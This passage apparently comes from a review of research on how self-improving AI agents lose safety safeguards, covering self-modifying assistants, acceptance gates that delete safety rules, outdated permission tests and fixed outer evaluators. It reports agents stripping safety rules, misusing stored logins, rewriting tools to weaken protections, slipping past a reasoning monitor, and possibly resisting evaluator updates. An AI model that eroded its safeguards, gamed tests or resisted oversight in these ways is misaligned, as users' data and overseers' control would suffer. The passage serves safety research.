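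The researchers suspected that the notes taught the agents how to carry out tasks but not when to refuse. To rule out prompt length as a cause, they replaced the notes with equally long instructions. GPT-4o's rate was then 38%, compared with 51% when it used notes it had collected as it worked. Notes about refusing harmful tasks reduced the problem but also made agents refuse more harmless requests. The models' weights never changed, so a weight commitment would not have revealed the loss of safety.

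*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studied personal assistants that could edit their own instructions, memory or tools in response to feedback. After the assistants had completed a series of ordinary tasks, the researchers turned off self-modification and tested each assistant alongside an unmodified copy. The modified assistants failed 316 of 720 safety tests, and the copies failed none.

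That contrast greatly overstates the effect, because the researchers searched for tests that only the modified assistant would fail. Across all 3,435 candidate tests, the modified assistants failed 32% and the copies 24%. The candidates also came from a search for failures, so neither figure estimates how often such assistants fail in normal use.

Changes to tools caused the most failures. One assistant rewrote a tool so that it hid sensitive details only on request, instead of by default. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught 71% of harmful outputs overall but only 55% of those caused by changed tools, because the reasoning could look harmless even when a changed tool led to a harmful output.

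### How a test can let safeguards disappear

Most self-improving agents keep a change only if it passes an acceptance gate, a test that compares the new version with the old. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) asked whether such gates preserve overlapping safeguards. They gave agents four written safety rules and ran 411 improvement loops. In most loops, the proposed changes deleted one rule at a time.

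In one environment, an assistant's notes contained another user's login details. Either of two rules was enough to prevent the assistant from using them, so deleting one had almost no visible effect. The researchers call a state protected if harm occurs in at most 5% of runs on tasks containing such a trap. If a deletion leaves the agent protected, an audit of k independent trap tasks will notice new harm with a probability of at most

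1 − 0.95ᵏ

or about 19% for four tasks. The gate then decides almost entirely on how many tasks the agent completes, and each accepted deletion removes a backup.

The simplest gate accepted any version that completed more tasks than the previous one. A stricter gate required the improvement to be statistically significant. The table shows how many loops lost protection with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The clean-up tasks involved deleting old entries while keeping any still in use.

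| Task | Successes lost by keeping all four rules | Loops that lost protection, simple gate | Loops that lost protection, strict gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using stored logins | 12 points | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Clean-up, four steps allowed | None | 5 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Clean-up, three steps allowed | 70 points | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

The strict gate worked well when a deletion looked beneficial only by chance. It did much worse when following the rules left too few steps to finish the task, because deleting them then produced a real gain. The strength of the evidence for a gain g, measured on n tasks, is approximately

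z = g√n / σ

where σ describes how much the results vary from task to task. The strict gate usually accepts a deletion if z exceeds about 1.6. With g = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, z is 0.9 for 20 tasks and 2.2 for 120, so a more thorough test is more likely to approve the deletion. In one set of experiments, all six loops that tested on 20 tasks stayed protected, while all six that tested on 40 lost protection.

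Lost backups matter when conditions change. One gate checked for new harm on every trap task in its batch but still accepted three deletions. The resulting agent misused logins in 2.5% of runs with its original model and in 57.5% when So and colleagues switched it to a weaker one. Freezing the safety text and testing each version with one rule removed at a time preserved the backups.

Freezing the text of safety rules doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow them. In three runs, GEPA, an existing prompt optimizer, kept every safety rule word for word. With a weaker model, two of the three resulting agents still misused logins.

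### When the test is out of date

A safeguard can also fail because conditions change after it is tested. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models repeatedly edited programs that check permission before acting. To save time, some programs stored the result and checked again only when the user's access token changed. These programs passed every test. The researchers then added a new kind of permission that someone else could withdraw without changing the token, so these programs continued to act after losing permission.

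The experiment included 48 runs that used selection code from existing systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. In 22 of them, the system kept selecting an unsafe program even though its archive contained a correct one, because it relied on scores from the old tests. When the researchers updated the scores, all 48 runs selected programs that passed the new tests. On a separate set of tests, three of the 48 were still unsafe, compared with 25 without the update.

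Detecting a failure doesn't help if the unsafe program keeps running. In 14 cases, the current program and both proposed replacements failed the tests. Keeping the current program left the system unsafe every time, while going back to the original program restored safety every time. But after some changes even the original may be unsafe, so Zhang and colleagues also tested a rule that reruns the current tests on older versions and pauses the system if none passes. In their main study, this rule ended with fully correct programs that still cost over 43% less to run than the originals.

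### What a fixed outer evaluator guarantees

These results suggest that an evaluator outside the system can guarantee that every version in use has met the same standard, however many times the system has rewritten itself, if two conditions hold. The system can't alter the evaluator's code, its tests, the evidence it reads or the rule for what happens after a failure, and no version can run until it has passed. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper suggests exploring a similar idea, an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest of the system and halt it.

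The guarantee covers only what the tests measure, and a system that tries many versions is likely to find any weakness in them. If each of 150 unsafe versions independently has a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 78%. This can happen without intent to deceive, because the selection process keeps whatever scores well. A more capable system might work out what the evaluator measures and aim for that instead of the evaluator's purpose. Tests that the system never sees make this harder, but they can miss failures too.

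The evaluator can't stay fixed forever either, because good tests can become outdated, as the permission experiment shows. Developers need a way to update it that the system can't use. This means distinguishing authorized changes in people's goals from unauthorized drift, which *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* identifies as an unsolved requirement. A realistic agent like the one Everitt and colleagues describe might have a reason to resist such updates, so developers' control over the evaluator can't depend on the agent's cooperation.

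Most of this evidence comes from systems that change their prompts, memory, tools or code, but not their model's weights. A system that retrained its own weights could also lose its tendency to refuse harmful requests through ordinary fine-tuning, as models did in Qi and colleagues' 2023 experiments. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that safety declined with every kind of self-modification it examined, including changes to the model itself. According to the survey, it is an open question whether any system can preserve a safety property through repeated changes when people have no control over its goals, feedback, updates or actions.
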